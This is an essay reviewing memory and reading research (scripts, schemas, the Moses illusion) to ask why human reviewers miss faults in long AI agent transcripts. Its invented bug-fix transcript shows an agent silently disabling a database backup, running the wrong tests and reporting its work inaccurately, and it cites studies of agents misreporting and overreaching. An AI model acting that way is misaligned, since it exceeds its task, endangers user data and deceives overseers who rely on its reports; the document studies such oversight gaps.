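# Script-driven blind spots when people review long AI agent transcripts

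## What reviewers read, and what a script-driven blind spot would be

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, use "model" for a fixed set of network weights and "agent" for a model with tools and an environment to use them in, such as a command line or a folder of files. Programmers now give agents whole tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug, and someone then has to judge whether the agent did the task properly. The main evidence is the agent transcript, a record of the run containing the request, the agent's commentary, its tool calls (the commands it issued), their results and its final report. Some papers call this a "trace" or "trajectory".

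Most steps in a transcript are routine, so a reader who knows how a bug fix normally goes may fill in the usual steps from memory. The reader may also overlook an odd step because nothing in the routine prompts a question about it. Psychologists have studied the first of these errors since the 1970s, using stories about restaurants and visits to the doctor. It is much less clear how far their findings apply to people reading agent transcripts.

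### Transcripts and their readers

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that structures a coding agent's transcript. The software sends the model everything so far: the request, the earlier messages, and the contents of any files it has opened. The model either answers or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, the software adds the result and sends everything back, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, log all of these events with time stamps, but both encrypt the model's reasoning. A reviewer of those logs can therefore read what the agent did and what it told the user, but has to guess at its reasoning.

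Reviewers can't assume that a person wrote every message labeled "user". In the Claude Code sessions behind *TraceDance* (2026), people wrote only about three quarters of the messages with that label. The surrounding software generated the rest, such as reminders and scheduled prompts.

Transcript lengths vary widely. Zhu and colleagues logged 4,265 sessions from 43 developers. The median session had 25 tool calls, which a patient person can read through, but the mean was 101, and one session in a hundred had 1,438 or more. The *TraceDance* sessions with Claude Code averaged 52 tool calls, and by the final turn the model was working from about 62,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *SearchAuditor* (2026) reports a similar average for agents that search the web, 65,000 tokens, about three quarters of which came from tool outputs. Pilditch and colleagues examined a much longer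 transcript, a single research run of 13 million tokens. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, whose work accounted for 89% of the tokens.

Users, agent developers and evaluators read agent transcripts with different goals and expectations. Users want to know whether to accept the work. Developers often already know that a run failed and want to find the cause. In the user study of *AgentStepper* (2026), for example, participants read a failed run to find the fault in the agent's own program. Evaluators test what agents can and will do. They collect thousands of transcripts and may not know whether a given run contains anything worth finding. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why, and that some of the transcripts that might show why are as long as a novel. A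 reader who knows that a fault exists will search differently from one who expects a clean run, so results from one group may not transfer to another.

### Schemas and scripts

A schema is a person's stored pattern of expectations. Most people's schema for a professor's office includes books, so they would be a little surprised to find none. A script is a schema for the usual steps of a routine activity and their order.

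The idea of a script came out of attempts to make computers understand stories. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) presented a program, SAM, that used scripts to follow accounts of everyday situations. The standard example is the restaurant script, which *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) sets out in a table adapted from Schank and Abelson's later book. The script has roles (customer, waiter, cook), props (menu, food, bill), entry conditions (the customer is hungry and has money), results (the customer has less money and is no longer hungry) and four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting.

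In one story, John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. Readers assume without hesitation that he ate and that a bill came, although the story mentions neither. The script has slots, and when the text leaves one empty, the reader fills it with the usual value, called a default. Bower and colleagues trace this idea to the "frames" of Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, whose scheme for storing knowledge in a machine had similar default values. Defaults are mostly helpful, because a story that spelled out every detail would be unreadable, and someone who orders a meal and pays for it has nearly always eaten.

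Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, describes a script as a chain of events that can branch. In the restaurant script, a customer may order from a waiter or take a tray in a cafeteria, but the paths meet again at the points that define the script, which are eating and paying. Schank also points out that people have no script for a situation they have never met. Someone who has never watched a programmer fix a bug therefore has few defaults to fill in.

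Programmers have such a script. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard routine for repairing a program in four phases: navigate to the likely fault, reproduce it with a failing test, patch the code, and validate the patch with further tests. Several agent programs put this plan into the model's standing instructions, but models follow it unevenly. Liu and colleagues compared runs by four models with the plan and found that GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction, while Devstral-small kept the phases in order but added steps that weren't in the plan. A reviewer who assumes that a run followed the routine will often be right, but will still misjudge a fair number of runs.

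### The hypothesis as two claims

The suspicion that scripts blind reviewers breaks into two claims, and the evidence could support either one without the other.

- **The filling-in claim:** reviewers credit the agent with expected steps that did not happen.
- **The passing-over claim:** reviewers overlook steps that did happen but fit no script.

The filling-in claim follows almost directly from the idea of default values, but the passing-over claim needs a further premise about attention, perhaps that people skim a long record for the milestones they expect and read little else. Schank discusses a customer who asks the waitress to yell at the chef, an event with no place in the restaurant script. The proposed system keeps the event and attaches a separate "complaining" script at that point. Results from Bower and colleagues also give reason to treat the two claims separately. Their readers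 confused unstated script actions with stated ones, but they remembered goal-relevant deviations from a script better than the script's own actions.

### An invented transcript

In the invented run below, a user reports that invoices dated the 31st are missing from monthly statements, and asks an agent to fix the fault and add a test for it.

| Step | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the project's files | A billing program and a folder of tests |
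| 2 | Searched for the date comparison that selects a month's invoices | The same comparison in two files, `statements.py` and `refunds.py` |
| 3 | Opened `statements.py` | The comparison stops one day early |
| 4 | Opened `test_billing_dates.py` | Twelve tests, none for the last day of a month |
| 5 | Edited `statements.py` to include the last day | File saved |
| 6 | Added a test for the 31st to `test_billing_dates.py` | File saved |
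| 7 | Turned off the nightly backup of the invoice database | Command completed |
| 8 | Ran `test_billing_address.py` | Fourteen tests passed |
| 9 | Displayed the edits to the two changed files | The new comparison and the new test |
| 10 | Reported to the user | The faulty comparison was in one place and is now correct; a new test covers the 31st; tests pass |

This work contains four deviations, which are points where the agent departed from what the task required or what the reader would expect. At a quick read, it still looks competent.

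The agent never reproduced the fault. Between steps 4 and 5 it should have run the program on an invoice dated the 31st and watched it fail. This is an **omission**, an expected step that never happened. It is the cleanest test of the filling-in claim because the transcript has no line that could draw a reviewer's attention. If the claim is right, many reviewers will later say the agent reproduced the fault. They can only have got that from the script, since the final report doesn't mention it. A fair test needs a control, an equally absent step that nobody expects, such as asking the user which calendar the company follows. If reviewers "remember" both steps equally often, they are just guessing yes.

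Step 8 is a **substitution**, meaning a wrong but similar step in place of the right one. The agent ran the tests for billing addresses, so the new test for the 31st has never run. This reads differently from an omission plus a stray extra command because another step fills the gap. If the filling-in claim is right, reviewers will take step 8 as "ran the tests" and move on, and they will do so more often the closer the wrong step is to the right one. A spelling checker run at step 8 would be easier to catch. Software that checks only whether each phase of a plan took place can make the same mistake.

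Turning off the backup is an **addition**, a step with no place in the script, so only the passing-over claim applies to it. That claim predicts that reviewers will fail to mention step 7, or at least will mention it less often than an equally serious fault inside an expected step. There is equally good reason to predict the opposite, because a backup command in the middle of a date fix is strange, and strange things stand out. If reviewers readily catch additions but credit the agent with steps it never took, the passing-over claim is wrong, but the filling-in claim could still be right.

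The last deviation needs two rows. The final report lists the faulty comparison in one place, but the search at step 2 found it in two, and `refunds.py` still has it. This is a **distant contradiction**, visible only by comparing passages far apart in the transcript. Each passage looks normal on its own, so the hypothesis predicts that a reader who checks every step against the script will miss the contradiction. But a miss would be weak evidence for the hypothesis, because hundreds of steps might separate the two passages in a real transcript, and people forget details over that distance with or without a script. To show that the script matters, an experimenter would have to hold the distance fixed and vary how expected the false statement is.

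All four have counterparts in real use. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected a coding agent or objected to what it did. In some, the agent reported a condition as met when the required file was missing, ran checks against the wrong target, or built infrastructure that nobody had asked for. The agent reported its own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the episodes and overreached in 10.20%. These percentages cover only problems that developers noticed and complained about, so they cannot show how often problems went unnoticed.

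### Scoring a reviewer

Signal detection theory uses two numbers to measure how well a reviewer detects faults. The hit rate is the share of faulty lines that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free lines that the reviewer flags. The second number matters because a reviewer who flags every line will find every fault.

Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* has a simple illustration from a memory test. One participant recognises 70% of the old items and another 75%, so the second seems to have the better memory. But the first wrongly says "old" to 5% of the new items and the second to 24%. The second participant is mostly just readier to say "old". The measure d′ (d-prime) combines the two rates into one figure for how well a person tells present from absent items:

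d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of the bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 93.32% becomes 1.5. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85% produce a d′ of 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell the two apart. The Claremont participants have d′ values of about 2.17 and 1.38, and the one with fewer hits has the higher value.

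d′ does not measure response bias, the general readiness to say yes. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute this mostly to a change in bias, so remedies that aim to sharpen perception would fail. Sensitivity and bias separate cleanly only under certain assumptions, chiefly that the evidence for present and for absent items follows bell curves of equal width.

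A script can raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for expected steps. As an invented example, suppose reviewers correctly confirm 95% of the expected steps that happened, but also "confirm" 60% of the expected steps that did not. For unexpected steps, suppose the figures are 70% and 10%. The reviewers look better on expected steps if we count only hits, but they are worse at telling whether those steps happened (a d′ of about 1.4, against 1.8 for unexpected steps).

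A reviewer who mentally fills in a step the agent skipped commits a false alarm if the question was "did the agent reproduce the fault?", but a miss if it was "is anything wrong with this run?"

### Not noticing, not remembering, dismissing

Suppose a reviewer approves the invented run without mentioning the backup. The reviewer may not have noticed step 7, may have noticed it but forgotten it before being asked, or may have noticed it and decided it was probably a harmless file lock.

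Radiology has the best-developed way of telling such cases apart. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reviews a study that tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the eyes never landed on the nodule. In 25%, they landed on it only briefly. In the remaining 45%, the clinician looked at the nodule for a long time or repeatedly and still did not report it. The proportions may differ for text, but if reviewers studied and excused a large share of the deviations they missed, making those steps easier to see will do little to reduce such misses.

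Skipping material isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Experts in medical imaging look at less of the image as they improve, and in one study that Wu and Wolfe cite, radiologists searched on average 26% of the lung tissue while covering 75% of the nodules. Reading by expectation saves a lot of effort and causes misses only when something appears where the reader doesn't expect it.

Forgetting is harder to separate from not noticing. Asking reviewers after they finish reading can't distinguish the two, and asking them to flag oddities as they read changes the task, because they are then looking for oddities. Asking them what they looked at doesn't help much either. In an experiment with pictures of scenes, viewers were no better at remembering where they had looked than at guessing where someone else would have looked.

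The distinction matters most for the claim that reviewers fill in missing steps, which could be true only of memory. A reviewer who marks faults line by line might notice while reading that the agent never reproduced the bug, then write in a summary the next morning that it had.

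## Memory experiments: how readers fill in the expected steps of a routine

The best evidence that people fill in missing steps comes from memory experiments, mostly from the late 1970s and the 1980s. In a typical experiment, people read stories that describe routine activities but omit some of the usual steps. Later, they try to remember which steps each story included.

Researchers first have to find out what the usual steps are. Bower and colleagues asked 161 Stanford students to list about 20 things that people generally do during one of five activities, such as attending a lecture or visiting a doctor. The lists overlapped heavily. Students who described going to a fancy restaurant produced 730 entries, and only four were actions that no one else listed. When the researchers split each group in half, the frequencies with which the two halves mentioned each action correlated at 0.80 or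 higher. They counted an action as part of the script if at least a quarter of the group mentioned it.

Lists like these have gaps because people don't mention what they take for granted. Bower and colleagues remark that traditional Japanese diners rarely think to mention taking off their shoes. The memory experiments that followed used too many stories to collect a list for each, so one of the researchers and a colleague wrote the scripts themselves. Researchers repeating this work with agent transcripts would do better to first ask programmers to list the steps of a bug fix, because otherwise the "expected steps" are only the experimenter's guesses.

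### Steps the story left out

In the recall experiment, 18 students read 18 stories of about eight lines each. Some of the stories shared a script, such as visiting a health professional (John sees a doctor, Bill a dentist and Harry a chiropractor). Each story included only some of the roughly 20 steps in its script. John's story, for example, has him check in with the receptionist but leaves out his arrival at the office. Twenty minutes later, the students wrote down what they remembered, word for word where they could.

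When students read only one story based on a script, 19% of the actions they recalled were script steps the story had left out. The share was 31% when they read two stories based on the same script, and 28% when they read three.

A second experiment tested recognition instead of recall. Forty-five students read the same stories and, about half an hour later, rated each test sentence from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had).

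| Stories read from the same script | Stated steps | Unstated script steps | Other false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| Two | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| Three | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

The other false sentences were plausible too, and typically paired a character or place from the stories with the wrong action. The students were good at rejecting them, so they weren't saying yes to everything. But the average rating of 3.91 for unstated steps is close to the middle of the scale. We can't tell from it whether the typical reader was unsure about the missing steps after one story, or whether some readers were sure they had read them and others were sure they hadn't.

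The rise from 3.91 to 4.81 is harder to explain by guesswork. Reading about Bill and Harry doesn't make it more plausible that John arrived at the doctor's office, so students guessing from general knowledge should give the same rating in every row. Mixing up the stories could explain part of the rise, since a student might remember Bill arriving at the dentist's and attribute the arrival to John. Bower and colleagues therefore looked separately at steps that appeared in none of the stories, and those ratings also rose, from 3.49 after one story to 4.75 after two or three. However, they hadn't balanced these items across the stories and wanted a better-designed repeat before relying on the result.

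Bower and colleagues explain this with what they call the partial copy model, in which reading a story leaves traces in two places. The reader stores the stated actions in a record of that story. Reading also activates the reader's general script, including the steps the story skipped, and each further story from the same script adds to the activation. When a test sentence matches nothing in the story's record, the reader falls back on the general script, finds the step highly active, and can't tell which story activated it. Bower and colleagues preferred this to a full copy model, in which each story gets its own completed script, because with separate copies one story could not affect memory for another.

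Someone who reviews agent transcripts all day is in a similar position to the students who read three related stories. If nine agents reproduced the fault before patching it, the reviewer may well remember the tenth doing so too, even if it didn't. In the experiment, the effect leveled off after two stories, so there is no reason to think it keeps growing with every run.

Scripts also distort people's memory of the order of actions. Twelve students studied decks of 12 cards, each stating one action, and later tried to put the shuffled cards back in the order they had seen. In most of the decks that described ordinary routines, Bower and colleagues had moved a few actions out of their normal places. Students put 50% of the normally placed actions back in exactly the right position, but only 18% of the displaced ones. For activities with no fixed order, such as a parade, they put 30% of the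 actions in exactly the right position. On average, students moved the displaced actions about 48% of the way back to their normal places in the script.

An earlier version of the experiment had shown no such drift. Every action in it was out of place, and students who forgot the order remembered that it was "all mixed up" and rebuilt it that way. So scripts seem to distort memory of the order most when a sequence looks mostly normal, as many agent runs probably do. If an agent runs the tests and then makes one more edit, the final program is untested, but a reviewer could easily remember the tests as coming last.

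### Copies and tags

Two related models explain why people confuse stated and unstated steps, and both predict that odd steps should escape the confusion.

*Memory for scripts in young and older adults* (Light and Anderson, 1983) credits the older model, the script-pointer-plus-tag hypothesis, to Schank and Abelson. Suppose a man in a story enters a restaurant, orders, puts a pen in his pocket and pays. According to the hypothesis, the reader stores a pointer to the whole restaurant script, to record that the usual things happened, and a tag for the pen. This record doesn't show that the story mentioned ordering but not eating.

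The later version is the schema-copy-plus-tag model. Nakamura, Graesser and colleagues (1985), in *Script processing in a natural situation*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. The reader recognises the activity and calls up the general script for it.
2. The reader makes a copy of the script for this particular story and fills some of its slots with actions that the story states.
3. The reader fills other slots by inference, with the usual values.
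4. Each action that doesn't belong to the script gets its own tag, attached to the copy.
5. At the test, the reader consults the copy and the tags, and may also work out from the general script what probably happened.

The copy doesn't have to contain every step of the script. A reader might neither read nor infer a minor step, such as putting a napkin on one's lap, and could then correctly say that the story didn't mention it. The pointer model can't account for this, because the pointer refers to the whole script.

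Under both models, d′, the measure of how well people tell present from absent items, should be zero for a very typical step such as eating. If the story leaves the step out, the reader infers it, so it goes into the copy just as it would if the story had stated it. The reader consults the same record in both cases and says yes equally often, which makes the hit rate equal to the false-alarm rate.

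An odd step leaves a tag if the story stated it and nothing if it didn't. In the simplest version, a share *t* of the tags survives until the test, and people who find no tag guess yes at some rate *g*:

hit rate = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *g*

false-alarm rate = *g*

The hit rate is higher as long as any tags survive, so d′ is above zero.

Invented figures show how large the difference could be. Suppose readers say yes to 80% of the typical steps that a story included and to 75% of those it left out. Their d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.75), or 0.17. For odd steps, suppose readers retain 65% of the tags and otherwise guess yes 15% of the time. The hit rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.15, or about 0.70, and d′ is z(0.70) − z(0.15), or 1.56. The readers say yes to more of the typical steps but can barely tell which were in the story.

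### Tests of the prediction

Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer (1979), in *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities*, confirmed the prediction in two experiments. Readers couldn't tell at all whether very typical actions had been stated, but did better with atypical ones. Typicality strongly predicted how often readers falsely recognized unstated actions (false alarms), but not how often they correctly recognized stated ones (hits).

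Those participants knew they were reading stories for an experiment. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens when people watch real events without expecting a test. Their 40 participants were students in two laboratory sections of a psychology course. In each section, the lecturer gave a 15-minute talk, telling students that it was only review and that they didn't need to take notes. During the talk he performed five actions that fit a lecture, such as underlining a word on the blackboard, and five that did not, such as bending a coffee stirrer. The two sections saw different actions. He then took the students to another room for 20 minutes, and when they returned he gave them a surprise test that listed the actions from both talks.

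The students said yes to 66% of the lecture-like actions that he had performed and to 62% of those he hadn't, so they were close to guessing. For the irrelevant actions, the figures were 56% and 23%. But the "relevant" actions, which included leaning against the blackboard and moving an eraser, were hardly central to a lecture, and a separate group of students rated them only moderately typical. The study therefore shows the confusion in a natural setting, but provides little evidence about steps whose absence would matter.

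Maki (1990), in *Memory for script actions*, used three levels of relevance. In a story about going for a bike ride, the relevance of "He got his bike out" is high, that of "He cleaned off his bike" is medium and that of "He stretched" is low. Thirty-six students read such stories on a computer. Half took the recognition test immediately, and the other half took it a week later. The table shows the results for these plain statements next to those from the lecture.

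| Study | Kind of action | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Relevant | 66% | 62% | 0.15 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Irrelevant | 56% | 23% | 1.02 |
| Maki | High relevance | 77% | 64% | 0.52 |
| Maki | Medium relevance | 70% | 33% | 1.21 |
| Maki | Low relevance | 68% | 25% | 1.52 |

In both studies, almost all of the difference comes from false alarms. Maki's readers could still tell to some extent which highly relevant steps they had read, so "no discrimination" is too strong as a general rule, though "poor discrimination" seems safe.

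Readers make more of these errors after a delay. Across all of Maki's items, false alarms rose from 21% on the immediate test to 34% after a week. For plain statements without added detail, they rose from 31% to 49%. Hits fell from 78% to 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* (Brewer and Nakamura, 1984) reports the same trend across a range of earlier experiments with texts and pictures. As people forget the details of what they read, they rely more on the script. A reviewer who writes up a run the next morning should therefore be more likely to credit the agent with a missing step than one who writes it up immediately.

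A good memory doesn't seem to protect readers much from filling in expected steps. Light and Anderson gave young and older adults a story about several days in the life of a man named Jack, who does routine things such as writing a letter and going grocery shopping. The young adults remembered more of the story, but the typicality of an action affected memory in much the same way in both groups.

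The script experiments give little evidence that people remember odd steps because they stop and look at them. Graesser and colleagues concluded that the form of the stored memory explained their results better than the effort readers had put in. Maki timed readers and found that they spent no reliably longer on actions with unexpected details than on those with expected ones, although they later remembered the unexpected details better. This may not hold for obviously bizarre material, because Brewer and Nakamura cite picture experiments in which people looked longest at objects that clashed with the scene.

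### Which odd steps people remember

Some things outside a script are easier to remember than others. In their last experiment, Bower and colleagues gave 24 students six stories of 22 to 26 sentences. Each story followed a script but contained three interruptions and three irrelevant remarks. An interruption hindered the character's goal or replaced it with another. An irrelevant remark, such as a comment on the menu's typeface, affected nothing. After ten minutes on another task, the students recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the script actions and 32% of the irrelevant remarks. The difference between script actions and irrelevant remarks was not reliable across stories, so it may not hold with other material.

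The three kinds of interruption also differed:

- **Obstacles**, such as a menu in French that the customer can't read: 60% recalled.
- **Distractions**, such as a waiter spilling soup on the customer: 56%.
- **Errors**, such as a waitress bringing a hot dog to someone who ordered a hamburger: 42%.

The hot dog is a substitution, and recall of such errors was not reliably better than recall of ordinary script actions. This suggests that reviewers could miss the error in step 8 of the invented transcript, where the agent ran the tests for billing addresses instead of billing dates. Maki found that readers were good at remembering unexpected details inside expected actions, such as putting food in the toaster to cook dinner, but a file called `test_billing_address.py` is much more like the hot dog.

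Abbott, Black and Smith (1985), in *The Representation of Scripts in Memory*, found that when readers met a detail of a routine, they inferred the larger step it belonged to. For instance, if they read that someone walked to the ticket counter and waited in line, they would infer that the person bought a ticket. Similarly, a reviewer who sees an agent run the wrong test file could remember "tested the fix" and forget the file's name, the only sign of the substitution.

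Omissions in these stories can be stated or silent. Nakamura and colleagues give leaving a restaurant without paying as an example of an action inconsistent with the script. A reader who is told that a man left without paying has a strange event to tag. But agents hardly ever state in a transcript that they moved on without reproducing the fault. They just go on to the next step, so the reader has nothing to tag.

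How well readers remember an added step depends a lot on how they interpret it. Turning off the backup at step 7 doesn't hinder the date fix, so by Bower and colleagues' definition it is an irrelevant remark, the kind that students remembered worst. But the researchers deliberately kept their irrelevant remarks dull, and noted that a startling one, such as a naked waitress, would surely be remembered. A reviewer who knows the risk of having no backup may find step 7 startling, while one who doesn't may take it for housekeeping and forget it. None of these experiments varied the reader's expertise in this way.

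### Does memory really work like this?

Some psychologists thought schema theories claimed too much. In *Is memory schematic?*, Alba and Hasher (1983) assembled a standard version of these theories with four processes. Readers store only some of the material, keep its meaning but not its wording, add relevant knowledge of their own, and combine all this into a single memory. When they remember, they reconstruct the original from what is left. Alba and Hasher reviewed the evidence for each process and concluded that memories are much richer and more detailed than the theory implies.

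The recall data from Bower and colleagues show that readers were not simply reciting the script. After 20 minutes, students who had read one story from a script recalled about 38% of its stated actions. They produced only about 7% of the unstated ones, if each story left out 12 steps, as the researchers somewhat arbitrarily assumed.

Another complaint was that schema theory could explain any result. People sometimes have better memory for what fits a schema, and sometimes for what doesn't. Brewer and Nakamura attribute a complaint of this sort to Thorndyke and Yekovich's *A critique of schema-based theories of human story memory* (1980). In defending the theory, Brewer and Nakamura accepted that it was still immature but argued that many of the conflicting results came from differences in method.

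One such difference is how researchers score recall. Bower and colleagues counted every script action that a student correctly recalled. Graesser and others, in a 1980 study, used the rate at which people "recalled" unstated actions to estimate how many of the correct answers were lucky inferences, and removed those. Maki gives the formula they used:

corrected recall = (recall rate − intrusion rate) ÷ (1 − intrusion rate)

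Suppose people write down 40% of the typical actions that a story stated and 25% of those it didn't. Their corrected score is 0.15 ÷ 0.75, or 0.20. If they write down 30% of the stated odd actions and 3% of the unstated ones, the score is 0.27 ÷ 0.97, or 0.28. Typical actions score higher than odd ones before the correction but lower after it, so two researchers could reach opposite conclusions from the same data. The corrected score is more useful to someone who depends on a reviewer's account of a run, because it estimates how much the account adds to what one could have guessed without reading the transcript.

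The timing of the test explains some of the other conflicting results. Readers tend to remember odd material as well as or better than material that fits the schema when they are tested soon after reading, but they tend to remember the material that fits better after a long delay.

Brewer and Nakamura explain the richness of memory by holding that people combine a record of the particular event with general knowledge, and they say that nearly all later schema theorists hold this view too. They reject the idea that people reconstruct everything from schemas, because then nobody could remember that the typewriter in an office was an Underwood. An office schema contains only a typewriter. This is a reasonable answer to Alba and Hasher's main point, although it gives up the strongest form of the theory.

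One recall result still conflicts with the tag model, which predicts that people should recall low-relevance actions better than high-relevance ones because only the former have tags. Maki found no difference, even after correcting for intrusions. Readers recalled actions of medium relevance best, possibly because such actions are distinctive enough to remember and still close enough to the script for the reader to retrieve them. If so, an addition unrelated to the task could be easy to recognise when someone asks about it but hard to recall unprompted. Reviewers usually have to recall such additions unprompted, because nobody gives them a list of suspicious steps.

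### From stories to transcripts

The experiments support the suspicion that reviewers can miss omitted steps. People remember expected steps that a story never contained, more so as time passes and more so after reading similar stories. Auditors make a comparable mistake about evidence in their working papers. Alba and Hasher's criticism implies a limit on how much reviewers are likely to invent, but the errors that remain involve expected steps, so a reviewer could still fail to notice that one is missing.

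For additions, the evidence goes partly the other way. Odd actions consistently produced the highest d′, when they should have produced the lowest if scripts simply made people blind to whatever doesn't fit. Still, the students at the lecture failed to recognise 44% of the irrelevant actions that had taken place in front of them 20 minutes before. Nobody asked these participants whether anything was wrong, so we can't tell from these results whether a person who remembers an odd step will also object to it.

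All of these experiments took the material away before the test. At the lecture, a confederate wiped the blackboard so that students couldn't check whether the lecturer had underlined a word. A reviewer usually can check, by searching the transcript for the moment when the agent reproduced the fault. Whether being able to check removes the problem depends partly on when people fill in the missing step, and the models differ on this. In the schema-copy-plus-tag model, readers can fill it in as they read, so they may finish believing that the step happened and see no reason to look back. In the partial copy model, they fill it in only when a question comes up, and a reviewer with the transcript open could then find the right answer. Memory tests of this kind can't easily separate the two models, because in both cases people wrongly say that the step happened.

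Agent transcripts are also much longer than the stories in most of these experiments, which would fit on a page. A reviewer who has reached the hundredth tool call depends on memory for the first ten, even with the whole file open. Checking for an omission is slow. One search can confirm that an agent ran a particular command, but an agent can reproduce a fault in many ways, so the reviewer may have to read everything before the patch to be sure that the agent used none of them.

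## Reading experiments: which errors people notice as they read

In the memory experiments, people answered questions about a story they could no longer see. A reviewer with a transcript open instead has to notice that a line on the screen is wrong. Psychologists have studied this mainly with trick questions. The best-known is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", though most of them know that Noah took the animals in the Bible.

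### The Moses illusion

Erickson and Mattson first measured the effect in 1981. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020), participants read a set of questions after a warning that some might be faulty and impossible to answer. Four of the questions contained a wrong name. Participants answered these as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, even though they knew the right names.

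In a second study, participants judged statements true or false instead ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark"), and the rate fell to 26.5%. The new wording also put Moses at the front of the sentence, so either change could have lowered the rate. An agent's final report consists of statements, but someone who skims it to find out whether the tests passed is answering a question, so the higher rate found with questions may be the better guide for that reader.

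The wrong name has to be plausible. In a third study, some participants read about Nixon taking the animals, and the illusion disappeared.

Speckmann and Unkelbach checked whether ignorance could explain the errors. They gave 200 people 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and afterwards asked for each key fact ("Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?"). Participants knew 73.2% of the facts. They had answered 54% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, and still 52% after excluding questions whose key fact they didn't know.

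### Where the failure arises

Reder and Kusbit (1991) considered four explanations, which Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, go through in turn.

Reder and Kusbit found that participants were faster and more accurate when told to ignore small errors and answer the gist of a question than when told to report the errors. This is evidence against the idea that people notice the error but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant, because they should then find it easier to report errors than to ignore them. Speckmann and Unkelbach thought this argument relied too much on participants following the instructions, so they offered "can't say" as an answer to every question. Students still answered 49% of the faulty questions as if they contained no error.

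People seem to read the wrong word even when they miss the error. Reder and Kusbit showed questions one word at a time, and participants spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it. If they had missed errors because they skipped the word, they should have spent less time on it.

Reder and Kusbit tested another possible reason people miss errors, which is that they fail to retrieve the fact they need. Participants studied the relevant facts just before the test, which made their answers faster and more accurate but didn't reliably help them detect errors. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) lists illusion rates of 31% with prior study and 35% without. Rereading the task description before opening a transcript may likewise do little to help a reviewer detect errors.

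The explanation left standing was that people read the word and have the right knowledge, but compare the two too loosely.

### Partial matching and shallow processing

Reder's group calls this loose comparison **partial matching**. The reader compares the terms of a question with a stored structure, such as the story of the Ark, and accepts the question if the two overlap enough. Moses and Noah are both old, bearded men in biblical stories about water, while Nixon has no such links to the Ark. Kamas and colleagues argue that memory has to work this way because the things we need to recognise rarely look the same twice. They mention S., a professional mnemonist with an extraordinarily exact memory, who had trouble recognising people because their expressions kept changing.

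In a later version of the account, which *The Moses illusion* quotes from Park and Reder, a first pass flags possible mismatches and a second inspects them carefully. The first pass misses a wrong word that is similar enough to the right one, so the second never inspects it.

The other main account is **shallow processing**, in which readers work out a sentence's meaning only in as much detail as they seem to need. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* describes the result as a "good enough" representation. In *Depth of processing, underspecification, and text change-blindness*, Sanford, Sturt and colleagues treat missed anomalies as evidence that readers often settle for a coarse interpretation.

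Partial matching predicts that whether readers notice a substitution depends mostly on how similar the wrong step is to the right one, and that trying harder will help only a little. Shallow processing predicts that it depends more on how closely they examine the step. Emphasis, instructions and mental load should then all affect detection, and readers should miss even a gross error when the context supplies an easy answer.

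Barton and Sanford (1993) found that people missed even gross errors, such as a question asking where the survivors of a crash should be buried. In Büttner's table of the results, detection rates across four wordings ranged from 26% to 46% when the crash involved a plane, and from 73% to 93% when it involved a bicycle. The error is the same in both cases, but burial is a much more natural topic after a plane crash. When the question was where to bury "the surviving dead", only 23% of people objected.

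Two more of their results matter for transcripts. In one experiment, 60% of people objected to burying "survivors", but only 17.5% objected when the people were described with words like "injured" or "wounded", which imply that someone is alive without stating it. In another, detection fell from 76% to 49% when the text included extra information relevant to the place of burial. Readers seem to look less closely at the rest of a sentence once they have what they need to answer.

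These results fit the shallow-processing account, but they don't rule out partial matching. People associate "survivors" with plane crashes far more than with bicycle crashes, so the word overlaps more with the plane-crash scene.

### Does trying harder help?

Kamas and colleagues tried four ways of helping people notice the wrong word in a question. They also recorded how often people objected to questions that had no wrong word, to separate the ability to spot errors from a general tendency to object. The illusion rate is the share of faulty questions that people answered as if nothing were wrong.

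| Help given | Illusion rate without it | Illusion rate with it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key name in capitals in a fact studied beforehand | 29% | 24% | Bias, if anything |
| Looking only for errors, without answering | 37% | 38% | Bias |
| Key name in capitals in the question itself | 34% | 25% | Sensitivity and bias |
| A preceding question about what sets the wrong name apart | 42% | 30% | Sensitivity |

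In the second row, people who only looked for errors caught 62% of the faulty questions, against 40% for those who also had to answer. The illusion rates barely differ because many of those who had to answer said "don't know". The people who only looked for errors also rejected more of the sound questions, 11% against 5%. From these averages, d′ is about 1.5 for them and 1.4 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They also took longer over each question.

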